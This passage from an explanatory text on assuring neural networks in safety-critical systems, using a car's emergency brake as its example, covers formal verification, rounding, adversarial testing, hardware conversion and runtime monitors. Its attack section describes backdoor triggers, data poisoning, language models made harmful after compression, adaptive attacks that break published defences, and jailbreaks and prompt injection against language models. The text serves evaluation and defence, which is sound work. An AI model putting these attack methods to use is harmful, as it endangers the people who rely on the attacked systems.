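The last column is a statistic about a test set, even though each result in it is a proof. A car will almost never receive an image that matches a test image to within two steps in every pixel, so the 66% is useful only as an estimate of how often the network would be robust around new images. That estimate requires test images that represent the domain.

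Some researchers get around the missing definition by using a second network that generates images. In one group of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier treats the generator and the network that estimates the distance as one large network with five inputs. It then tries to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance for every picture generated from a small range of inputs. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems, and 12 of the properties were false. Such a proof covers only generated pictures, so engineers also need evidence that these match real camera images.

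### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of operations depends on the hardware and software, and on parallel processors it can change from one run to the next.

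Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit differences in how computers carry out a network's arithmetic. They built a network that classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. They also built networks whose behavior depended on the order of additions. None of the verifiers they tested detected the dependence on precision, because each proved properties of a network that differed from the one in use.

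An ordinary network has no such hidden switch, and rounding usually changes its outputs only slightly. The danger from rounding is greatest when a property holds by a narrow margin. The hand-worked proof above has no margin, because two of its boxes have a lower bound of exactly 0.3. A verifier that accounts for rounding error would round that bound down and might have to split those boxes again.

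According to Szász and colleagues, interval bounds hold for the deployed network if its computer always performs operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. These conditions are more realistic for a small dedicated chip than for a graphics processor, and engineers would have to verify the network after converting it for that chip. Modelling the rounding can also be slow. George and colleagues report that one stage of training a controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary software and 1,212 seconds in Lean with an explicit model of 32-bit rounding.

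### Small networks with measurable inputs

Defenders of formal verification can reply that most of these objections concern networks that process camera images. Small control and advisory networks often have a few inputs with physical units, and engineers can state what the outputs should be. Collins Aerospace wrote rules for the network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, such as a permitted range of predictions for a given range of sensor readings. Seven verifiers solved all 62 of the resulting verification problems. Researchers also wrote 12 problems for nine standard control tasks, to check whether a safety condition holds across the entire permitted range of states, not just near some test cases. Three verifiers solved all 12, proving six properties and disproving the other six.

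The reply is convincing for these networks, but the proofs cover only the properties that engineers specified. ACAS Xu could satisfy all ten of its properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. Proofs about a controller also need a model of the machine it controls. In the quadcopter problems, that model is a neural network trained to approximate how the aircraft moves, so its errors could invalidate the conclusion for a real aircraft.

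Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proof on the parts of a system whose correctness people can specify, and writing down what those parts assume about the rest. For example, engineers could prove that the emergency brake's software commands full braking whenever the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds, the detector reports a pedestrian and the runtime monitor accepts the image. They would still need test sets, simulation and road trials to assess whether the detector reports the pedestrian.

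## Tests against deliberate attack

A proof covers every input in a defined set, but engineers can rarely define a set that contains everything an attacker might put in front of a camera. So they attack the system themselves to see whether it fails.

Failure rates from ordinary use can't replace tests against deliberate attack, because an attacker chooses which inputs the system receives. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 is of a certain kind, and a car fails in 5% of those. In ordinary traffic, this causes 5 failures in 10 million encounters. An attacker who stages that kind of encounter makes the car fail 5% of the time, and one who works out which versions of it cause the failure can make the car fail almost every time.

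Tests with random noise reveal little about how a network will handle a deliberate attack. If each of an image's 150,528 colour values changes slightly at random, most of the effects on the network's output cancel out. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the output the same way, the effects add up. In a simple model where every value matters equally, the combined effect is about √150,528, or 388, times larger. A network can therefore classify an image correctly under random noise but get it wrong after a chosen change that is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

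### Who the attacker is

Every security test needs a threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by what the attacker knows, can change and wants. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract confidential information from it. An attacker may also want to bypass a generative model's restrictions on harmful use.

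These are some of the attacks in the taxonomy, with invented examples for the emergency brake:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs during use | A roadside pattern that the detector reports as a pedestrian |
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Added images that teach the detector to overlook people in one kind of uniform |
| Backdoor | Training data and later inputs | A detector that works normally but misses anyone standing near a certain symbol |
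| Supply-chain tampering | A model or code from a supplier | Altered parameters in a network that the developers downloaded |
| Model extraction | Queries to the finished model | A copy of the detector on which to prepare other attacks |

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box test, the testers know everything about the system, including its parameters and defences. In a black-box test, they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Black-box tests are closer to most real attacks, but keeping the system's details secret gives little protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, which a detector running at ten images a second would process in under two minutes. Attackers can also develop an adversarial example on their own model and use it on the target, because different models often make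 the same mistakes.

White-box tests show what would happen if attackers learned how a detector works. They are relevant even when a manufacturer keeps its detector secret and might consider such tests unrealistically harsh, because anyone who buys the car has the detector, and its details may not stay secret for the life of the car.

### Poisoned data, hidden triggers and suppliers

Ordinary tests reveal poisoning that makes a model worse at everything, but not a backdoor, which causes wrong answers only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. If no test image contains the trigger, a pedestrian detector can find all 3,000 pedestrians in the test set and still miss every pedestrian who appears with the trigger on the road. The trigger can be an everyday object. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or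 earrings triggered errors.

Developers can look for poisoned examples by searching the training data for outliers, but this works best when the attacker has added many of them. They can also try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, or train a second model to recognise models that have been tampered with. Most of these methods assume the trigger is a fixed visual pattern, and some of the data-cleaning methods failed when researchers tested them on malware classifiers. Without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor also looks the same as a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, if a classifier learned to recognise bears by the snow behind them, the snow would act much like a trigger even though no attacker had planted it.

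Poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker needs some influence over training. The documented cases mostly involve systems that keep learning from new data. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Freezing a model after training, as engineers do for most critical uses, prevents this kind of attack until the model is retrained.

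Attackers can still tamper with the supply chain, because few developers build everything themselves. Researchers have built language models that behave harmlessly at full numerical precision but harmfully after standard compression, so testers who examine only the original would approve a dangerous model. Others have described backdoors that no inspection could detect, though it is unclear whether these are practical. Evaluators therefore also need records of where the data and models came from, and cryptographic checks that nobody has changed them since.

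### Robust accuracy

Testers commonly summarise resistance to evasion in one number:

> robust accuracy = inputs classified correctly under every permitted change / all test inputs

The threat model specifies how an attacker may change an input, such as by shifting each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Because testers can't try every permitted change, they run attacks and count the inputs that the model still handles correctly. This count is an upper limit on the number of inputs that withstand every permitted change, since a better attack might cause more errors. A mathematical proof, where feasible, gives a lower limit.

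Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. One attack causes it to misclassify 30 of these, and another causes it to misclassify 40, including 20 that the first attack also changed. Robust accuracy is 60% against the first attack alone and 50% against the second alone. Together the attacks succeed on 50 images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers that tests every entry with the same set of automatic attacks, AutoAttack. An older copy of its table, reproduced in *Initial Query*, lists a network from 2023 first. That network correctly classified 93.27% of small photographs when they were unchanged and 71.07% under attack. Its developers had added 50 million synthetic images to the training data. For comparison, the proofs described earlier covered 35% of images for changes of 8 steps.

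Even 71% is far below what a safety function needs, since the emergency brake's detector may miss at most 7% of nearby pedestrians. The 71% also covers only small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that robustness from adversarial training (training a network on attacked examples) does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

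Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. The emergency brake could therefore miss more pedestrians every day, in return for protection against an attack that may never happen. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the attack is, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

### Why the attacker has to adapt

Many defences have looked strong only because the first tests were weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* gives the main examples for images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all 13 defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. In each case, the researchers used adaptive attacks, which they designed for the particular defence.

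In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examine a defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on a set of images in ten classes. But most attacks find harmful changes to an image by following the slope of the network's loss function, and this defence made the slope so jagged that they got stuck. This effect, called gradient masking, hides harmful changes from standard attacks but doesn't remove them.

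Zhang and colleagues first checked the attack itself. They used a published method that modifies a network so that every test image has a misclassified image close by, which a competent attack should find. The original attack found it for only 60% of the images. They then adapted their own attack to the defence in stages:

| Attack | Robust accuracy, 10 classes | Robust accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
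| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Basic attack with more steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a version without the masking step | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the defence's random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

None of these stages needed a new idea. The defence's developers had also pointed out that attacks on it produced changes that looked meaningful to people, as attacks on some robust networks do, but this turned out not to be evidence of robustness. The results come from only 100 images, so the final figures are uncertain by several percentage points, but this is small compared with a drop of about 50 points.

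Attacks used to test a defence can also contain errors. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the rules permitted, and one of the defence's developers found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

More recent results follow the same pattern. Some defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how researchers first lowered their estimated robust accuracy to about 46.8%. Others then removed the effect of the defence's randomness and got 16.8%. In *TARO* (2026), the robust accuracy of two standard versions fell to 0.0% under an attack that makes smooth changes outside the usual limits. A newer method kept about 85% in the same test, but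 given this history, it would be wise to wait until other researchers have tried to break it before relying on it.

Some defences are meant to stop attackers who can only query a model and see its scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that a leading one, which its developers had described as resistant to adaptive attacks, fell from 61.7% to 41.5% after a simple change in the attacker's tactics. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With image compression, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, it dropped from 39.6% to 12.1%.

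An adaptive attack can also be badly tuned. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests its own defence with an attack designed to both fool the classifier and avoid detection. With no emphasis on avoiding detection, robust accuracy was 39.6%. With a little, it fell to 27.2%, but with ten times as much it rose to 34.7% because the attack was less focused on fooling the classifier. Testers who had tried only the first and last settings would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

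### Defences for language models

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, which makes two further attacks possible. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will process while carrying out a task for someone else.

Researchers often test defences against these attacks with a fixed list of old prompts. A defence can learn to block every prompt on the list and still be just as vulnerable to new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites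 a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight prompt-injection defences tested.

Automatic attacks are less reliable on text than on images, so a person may still break a defence that survives them. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the researchers' automatic search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Filters still stop unsophisticated attackers, but a developer who reports an attack success rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks has measured only how well the defence handles that list. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on the defence of Google's models, makes the same criticism of many academic tests and describes using adaptive attacks instead.

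### Attacks on production cars

Laboratory attacks usually target a single network, but a car's response also depends on its other software and sensors. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined how general such results were. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands and tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the car.

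The researchers drove each car past stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They made the stickers using publicly available networks because the cars' own software was secret. Two of the 30 combinations of attack, network, sign and car worked, a success rate of 6.7%. The attacks' inventors had averaged 51.6% on networks they hadn't used to design the attacks.

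The laboratory results didn't predict which attack would work best on the cars. The attack with the highest laboratory success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car in all three attempts. Two attacks succeeded, both against that car's stop-sign recognition, and neither worked on its speed-limit recognition.

One likely reason for the low overall rate is that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after detecting them. Wang and colleagues showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. The car still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

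Suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰), because it has to work at all ten. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds in 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), because it has to work only once. Laboratory studies typically average over images, which makes the first attack look nine times as effective as the second. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

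Likewise, a pattern that the camera misclassifies as a pedestrian triggers the emergency brake only if the radar also detects an object on a collision course.

The car tests don't show that production cars are secure. Each combination had only three attempts, and an attack that fails all three times could still have a success rate of up to 63%, with 95% confidence. Some of the attacks were also several years old. Nobody had adapted the attacks to these cars, whereas a determined attacker could buy one and keep trying.

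### Models that provide the security

Some models are themselves security measures, such as those that look for malicious files or network intrusions. Here the attack is the event the model has to detect, and it is usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, and one event in 100,000 is an attack. In 10 million events:

| | Number | Alarms |
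|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless events | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms are real, or roughly one in 100. If the network produces 10 million events a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking every alarm takes more than 800 hours of work a day. Analysts who can't keep up will start to ignore alarms, including real ones.

Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real. To make half of them real, developers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless events. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low takes about 300,000 independent harmless events without a false alarm. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would not reveal this problem, because 99.9% of the alarms in it would be real. Testers therefore have to report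 the false-alarm rate separately and recalculate the share of real alarms for the expected frequency of attacks.

The 99% also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers can change their files until the detector passes them, though the changed files must still work. If testers count altered malware that no longer runs as a successful evasion, they make the detector look worse than it is. *CARE* (2024) found that researchers who combine several detectors generally test them against single or simple attacks, not against an attacker who adapts.

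Real attackers often use simple tricks, so tests should include these as well as sophisticated attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, so it may be missing the most successful evasions.

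### Testing on the future

Attacks change over time, so developers should train a detector only on data from before a certain date and test it on data from after that date. A random split would put variants of the same program in both sets. It would also let the detector learn from files newer than some of those it is tested on, which couldn't happen in real use.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of malware from families it was trained on and 50% from new ones. A random split puts nearly every family in the training data, so the measured rate is close to 99%. If 30% of next year's malware comes from new families, the detector will catch about 84%. The training labels should also be limited to those available at the time of training. If experts recognised a file from January as malicious only in June, a detector trained in March couldn't have learned that it was malicious.

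Testing month by month also shows how quickly a detector gets worse and how often it needs retraining. But frequent retraining on newly collected files gives attackers more chances to poison the data, as they did with VirusTotal.

Developers often don't know what is in a language model's training data. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine kinds of error. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the errors present. Papers on finding and repairing software vulnerabilities had the most errors on average.

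Some of these errors are hard to avoid, and a reviewer often can't prove that a model saw the test data. Evertz and colleagues therefore also measured what several of them do to results:

- **Leaked test data.** Adding 20% of the test data to a model's training raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11.
- **Shortened inputs.** Some models read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of a program. About 49% of the vulnerable functions were longer, so the flaw may have been in the part that the model never received.
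- **Unclear versions.** Different versions of a model with the same name, or the same version stored at lower precision, differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

They also found papers that tested one model and drew conclusions about others. Such conclusions can be unreliable. In the car tests, attacks that had fooled several research networks mostly failed.

### What a security test can support

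The zero-failure rule doesn't work for attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample of what future attackers will think of. Even if 3,000 attempts fail, the next attacker's success rate could still be 100%. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

A security test can still support a claim about the attacks that the testers tried, with a stated effort and date. For the emergency brake, with invented numbers, it might be:

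In November 2026, three specialists spent 30 days trying to cause ghost braking with printed boards of up to one square metre beside the road. They had full knowledge of the detector and its monitor. The car braked for their best board in 2 of 200 new passes.

The 200 passes show with 95% confidence that this board's success rate is at most about 3% in the conditions tested. A better board could succeed more often. The testers' effort matters because it indicates what resources an attacker would need to do better. A system that withstands three specialists for 30 days will deter many vandals but perhaps not a government.

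The date of a security test matters because attacks improve and take less effort over time. *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025) measures whether language models can break published image defences without human help, and described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of the time. As models get better at this, an attack that once took an expert weeks may take a program hours. Manufacturers therefore need to repeat security tests during a product's life, even if the product hasn't changed.

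Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing. Designers of applications that read untrusted text can assume that some prompt injections will succeed and restrict what the model can do. Designers of an emergency brake can likewise assume that some attacks on the camera will succeed and limit how hard the car brakes when only one sensor reports a pedestrian.

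## Tests on the final hardware and of runtime monitors

Engineers usually run the tests described so far on powerful computers. To run the network on the car's smaller computer, they have to convert it and connect it to the car's camera and software. Either step can change the network's outputs.

| Step | What can change | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to a portable file | Operations, order of the image data | Load the file on the target and compare outputs with the original, layer by layer if they differ |
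| Compilation for the chip | Order of operations, rounding | Compare decisions on the same inputs |
| Reduced precision | Every parameter | Compare decisions, especially close ones |
| Integration with sensors and other software | Colours, scaling, timing | Run the whole chain, from the raw camera signal to the brake command |
| Operation | Delays, free memory, hardware faults | Timing tests, long runs, deliberate faults |

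### Export and compilation

Exporting a network means writing its structure and parameters to a file that other software can read, but that software may not support every operation in the network. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating deployment to Qualcomm chips, notes that developers often have to replace unsupported operations, and that conversion tools may rearrange the image data in a way that makes it incompatible with the code around the network.

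Some export faults are obvious because the model doesn't load, but others leave a model that runs with slightly wrong outputs. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a network that finds damaged buildings by comparing images from before and after the event. One version lost 3.24 percentage points of its score on the target board, probably because the board's software used a different convention for lining up the two images. All the other models, which didn't use this operation, lost less than 0.4 points at the same precision.

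A compiler then translates the network into instructions for the chip. It may merge or reorder operations to save time, which changes the rounding. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) measured output differences of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ for ordinary networks. None changed a classification, but compilers don't guarantee that classifications will stay the same.

Object detectors are more sensitive than classifiers to small numerical differences because they propose many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score and discard those that overlap it. If two boxes have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is kept. In *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, Li (2025) fixed one such case by sorting the boxes by score and then by position. Of the paper's 168 comparisons, 48 failed at the strictest tolerance and 44 still failed when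 the tolerance was 1,000 times looser, so the results don't support Li's claim that tiny numerical differences cause most disagreements between processors.

### Rounding to eight bits

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. They often quantise the network for the product, converting the numbers to 8-bit integers to save memory and time. Eight bits can represent 256 values. If a network's parameters lie between −1 and 1, these values are 2/255, or about 0.008, apart, so rounding changes each parameter by up to about 0.004.

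Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a rounded parameter. If all the rounding errors had the same sign, the sum could be wrong by almost 4. If they are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically wrong by about 0.07. An error of that size rarely changes a decision unless the decision was close.

Engineers also have to round the values that pass between layers. They find the range of these values by running a few hundred sample images through the network, a step called calibration, so the result depends partly on which images they choose.

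In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public networks with four common tools and compared their decisions with those of the originals. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. Four of the main 8-bit versions of image classifiers stayed within one percentage point of the original accuracy but changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions.

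The version whose answers changed the most differed from the original on 320 of 7,854 images. It corrected 102 mistakes, made 114 new ones and replaced 104 wrong answers with other wrong answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the corrections nearly offset the new mistakes. In a pedestrian detector, the new mistakes could all be failures to detect people whom the original detected. A second version, calibrated with different images, gave different answers from the first on 3.4% of images.

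Where conversion caused little loss of accuracy, most changed decisions were on images for which the original network had barely preferred one answer to another. Rane therefore compared the original and converted networks on 200 training images with the closest decisions. This comparison detected changes in all 40 image-classifier versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, while 200 random images detected changes in 38. The check uses few enough images to repeat after every conversion. It shows only that something has changed, so engineers still need to run the full test set on the converted network to learn whether the changes are dangerous.

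### The same file on different chips

The same 8-bit model file can give different answers on different processors. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one such file on several processors. Two processors agreed on all 1,000 test images if they used the same routine for integer arithmetic, but disagreed on 35 to 42 if they used different routines. At 32-bit precision, the processors always agreed.

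How the software rounds numbers may matter more than which chip it runs on. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that two ARM processors produced identical outputs even though they used different instructions for the arithmetic.

These disagreements complicate a common safety measure, which runs the same network on two different chips and compares their outputs to detect a fault in either. If fault-free chips disagree on 4% of images, the comparison raises a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds at ten images a second. Engineers can make the comparison tolerate more disagreement, but it will then miss some real faults.

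Shin also found a much worse failure, in which one Qualcomm chip ignored the scaling factors in the file and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The network compiled and ran without an error message. Qualcomm's own conversion tool restored accuracy to 73.5%. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is safer because a network that doesn't compile can't be deployed.

### Cameras and image processing

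Before an image reaches the network, the camera and other software compress it, resize it and convert its colours. *SysNoise* (2023) identifies differences in decoding, resizing and colour conversion as common causes of mismatch between training and deployment. In *ML-EXray* (2021), the wrong scale for pixel values reduced accuracy by up to 20%, and turning the image by 90 degrees reduced it by 21% to 39%. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14–17% of images received different classifications on different phone models.

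Processing images correctly doesn't remove every difference between devices. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a hospital-trained network on images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Squeezing the images into the required shape gave an average error of 49 mm. Adding borders to preserve their proportions reduced the error to about 17 mm. Even the best method left a 6.9-fold gap between the devices.

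Engineers can find processing faults by running the same raw recording through the training software and the product's software, then comparing the resulting network inputs. They also need new test images from the product's camera.

### Checking the built model against the trained one

Aviation engineers divide a system into items, which are pieces of software or hardware with their own requirements. They check each item against its requirements, but the combined system can still be wrong when every item passes. For example, one item might correctly output brightness values from 0 to 255, while the next correctly runs a network that expects values from 0 to 1.

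The draft aviation standard ED-324 requires engineers to check, after integrating the built model into the system, that it still behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that nobody can verify this by examining individual items. EASA also expects developers to document every transformation and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the chip or the development tools, they must work out which evidence to produce again.

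Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, recommend checking that a model keeps its accuracy, generalisation and robustness after it is converted to run on the final hardware. Comparing outputs on ordinary images tests only part of this, because a converted detector might match the original in daylight but make more errors on noisy images.

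### Timing and memory

A correct detection can arrive too late to prevent a collision. At ten images a second, the emergency brake has 100 milliseconds to process each image. If one image in 1,000 takes one second, the average processing time rises by only about 1 millisecond, but a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres before that result arrives.

Engineers look for the worst-case execution time. They can calculate an upper limit from the program and a model of the processor, but this is difficult when several programs compete for the same memory. They can also measure many runs and add a safety margin. Even if 3,000 independent runs all finish in time, up to 0.1% of runs could still be late, which at 10 images per second is one late image every 100 seconds.

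The network usually performs the same operations on every image, so its timing is fairly predictable, but sorting the boxes can take longer when there are more of them. Timing tests should therefore include crowded streets, as well as a hot processor and all the other programs that run in the car.

Shin's measurements show why engineers can't infer speed from how much calculation a network needs. Converting a network to 8 bits roughly halved its running time on two processors but lengthened it by 65% to 76% on two others, which lacked a suitable instruction. One detector needed slightly less calculation than an image classifier but processed images 26 times more slowly, because it had far more output to transfer. In another test, a missing library made the software switch without warning from the graphics processor to the main processor, and the running time rose from 0.41 to 11.83 milliseconds.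 Most of these figures are medians or come from single runs, so they don't establish a worst-case limit.

Memory can also run out. A network with 7 million parameters needs 28 MB at 32 bits per parameter or 7 MB at 8 bits, plus space for intermediate results. Engineers can reserve all the memory when the car starts, measure peak use in the most demanding scenes, and run the system for days to find slow leaks.

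### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the car's real computer to a closed-loop simulator. The computer runs the final software at normal speed, so the test includes delays that a purely simulated test may leave out.

For example, if the radar's measurements are 100 milliseconds older than the camera's, a car at 70 km/h is about 2 metres closer to the pedestrian than the radar reading shows. Engineers can also disconnect the camera, delay images or restart the computer just before a simulated pedestrian steps out.

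The simulator has to produce images as fast as the car's computer needs them. If it takes 150 milliseconds to draw an image that is due after 100, the test adds a delay that the car wouldn't have. Feeding images directly into the computer also bypasses the lens and sensor, so engineers still need to test the complete car on a track.

### Hardware faults

Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that gives its digits. In 0.5, flipping the highest exponent bit changes the value to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006.

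In an 8-bit parameter between −1 and 1, flipping the sign bit shifts the value by about 1, for example from 0.5 to −0.5. This does less damage than a flip that produces a value like 10³⁸, but it is harder to detect. A range check would catch 10³⁸ but not −0.5, which is within the normal range.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately flip bits and observe the effects. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that, in the worst cases, one flipped bit could make an object detector report more than 100 false objects in an image or lose about 90% of the objects it had found.

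Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an open-source driver assistance system in a closed-loop simulator (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*). They flipped two bits at a time because standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. Such systems have more than 53 billion possible pairs, and randomly chosen pairs caused no collisions. They then searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the one ahead. Of 400 drives, 24.5% had a forward collision and 61% had a side collision.

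Random faults are more relevant to accidental failures, while deliberately chosen faults show what an attacker who could alter memory might achieve. Neither result gives a failure rate per hour, because that rate also depends on how often bits flip. Simulated faults may also differ from real ones. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that fault rates from programmable prototype chips don't carry over directly to finished chips.

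Researchers can measure the rate of radiation faults more directly by putting the hardware in a neutron beam. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) used beams of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. The rate at sea level is 13 per square centimetre per hour, so an hour in the beam is equivalent to about 110,000 years on the ground. Ten wrong outputs in ten hours of beam time would correspond to about one wrong output per billion hours of use.

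Some wrong outputs are harmless. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) separates errors that change a classification from those that alter only the numbers behind it. For the emergency brake, engineers would also count the errors that cause ghost braking or a missed pedestrian. A fault in a stored parameter is especially dangerous because it affects every image until the computer reloads the network, so tests also need to show that the computer detects such faults and recovers in time.

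### How runtime monitors work

Engineers can't test every situation or hardware fault beforehand, so they add runtime monitors. EASA's guidance, as described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, output and internal representation of the situation.

An input monitor checks for images unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to explain why a network might fail. In a car built for Europe, the network might fail on a Chinese sign because it is outside the car's domain, or on a rare European sign within that domain because there were too few training examples. The network might also have failed to learn a sign that appeared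 often enough in training. An input monitor is unlikely to catch this last failure because the image resembles the training data.

A plausibility check compares the output with other information. If the radar measures an object's distance as 40 metres and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall should fill about 43 pixels. A detection 200 pixels high would imply a person 8 metres tall. A check can also flag pedestrians who vanish between images or move impossibly fast.

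### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If a monitor catches 90% of those misses and the car then responds safely, the rate of unhandled misses is one in 10,000. But developers often measure the 90% on inputs other than the detector's misses, such as photographs from a different dataset.

The detector misses 1,000 of every million pedestrians. If 200 of these misses are in unfamiliar images, where the monitor catches 90%, and 800 are in ordinary-looking images, where it catches 10%, the monitor catches 180 + 80 = 260. The remaining 740 give a miss rate of about one in 1,350, well above one in 10,000.

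Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how well they detect the network's errors. Their experiments showed that the monitor best at detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily the best at detecting errors.

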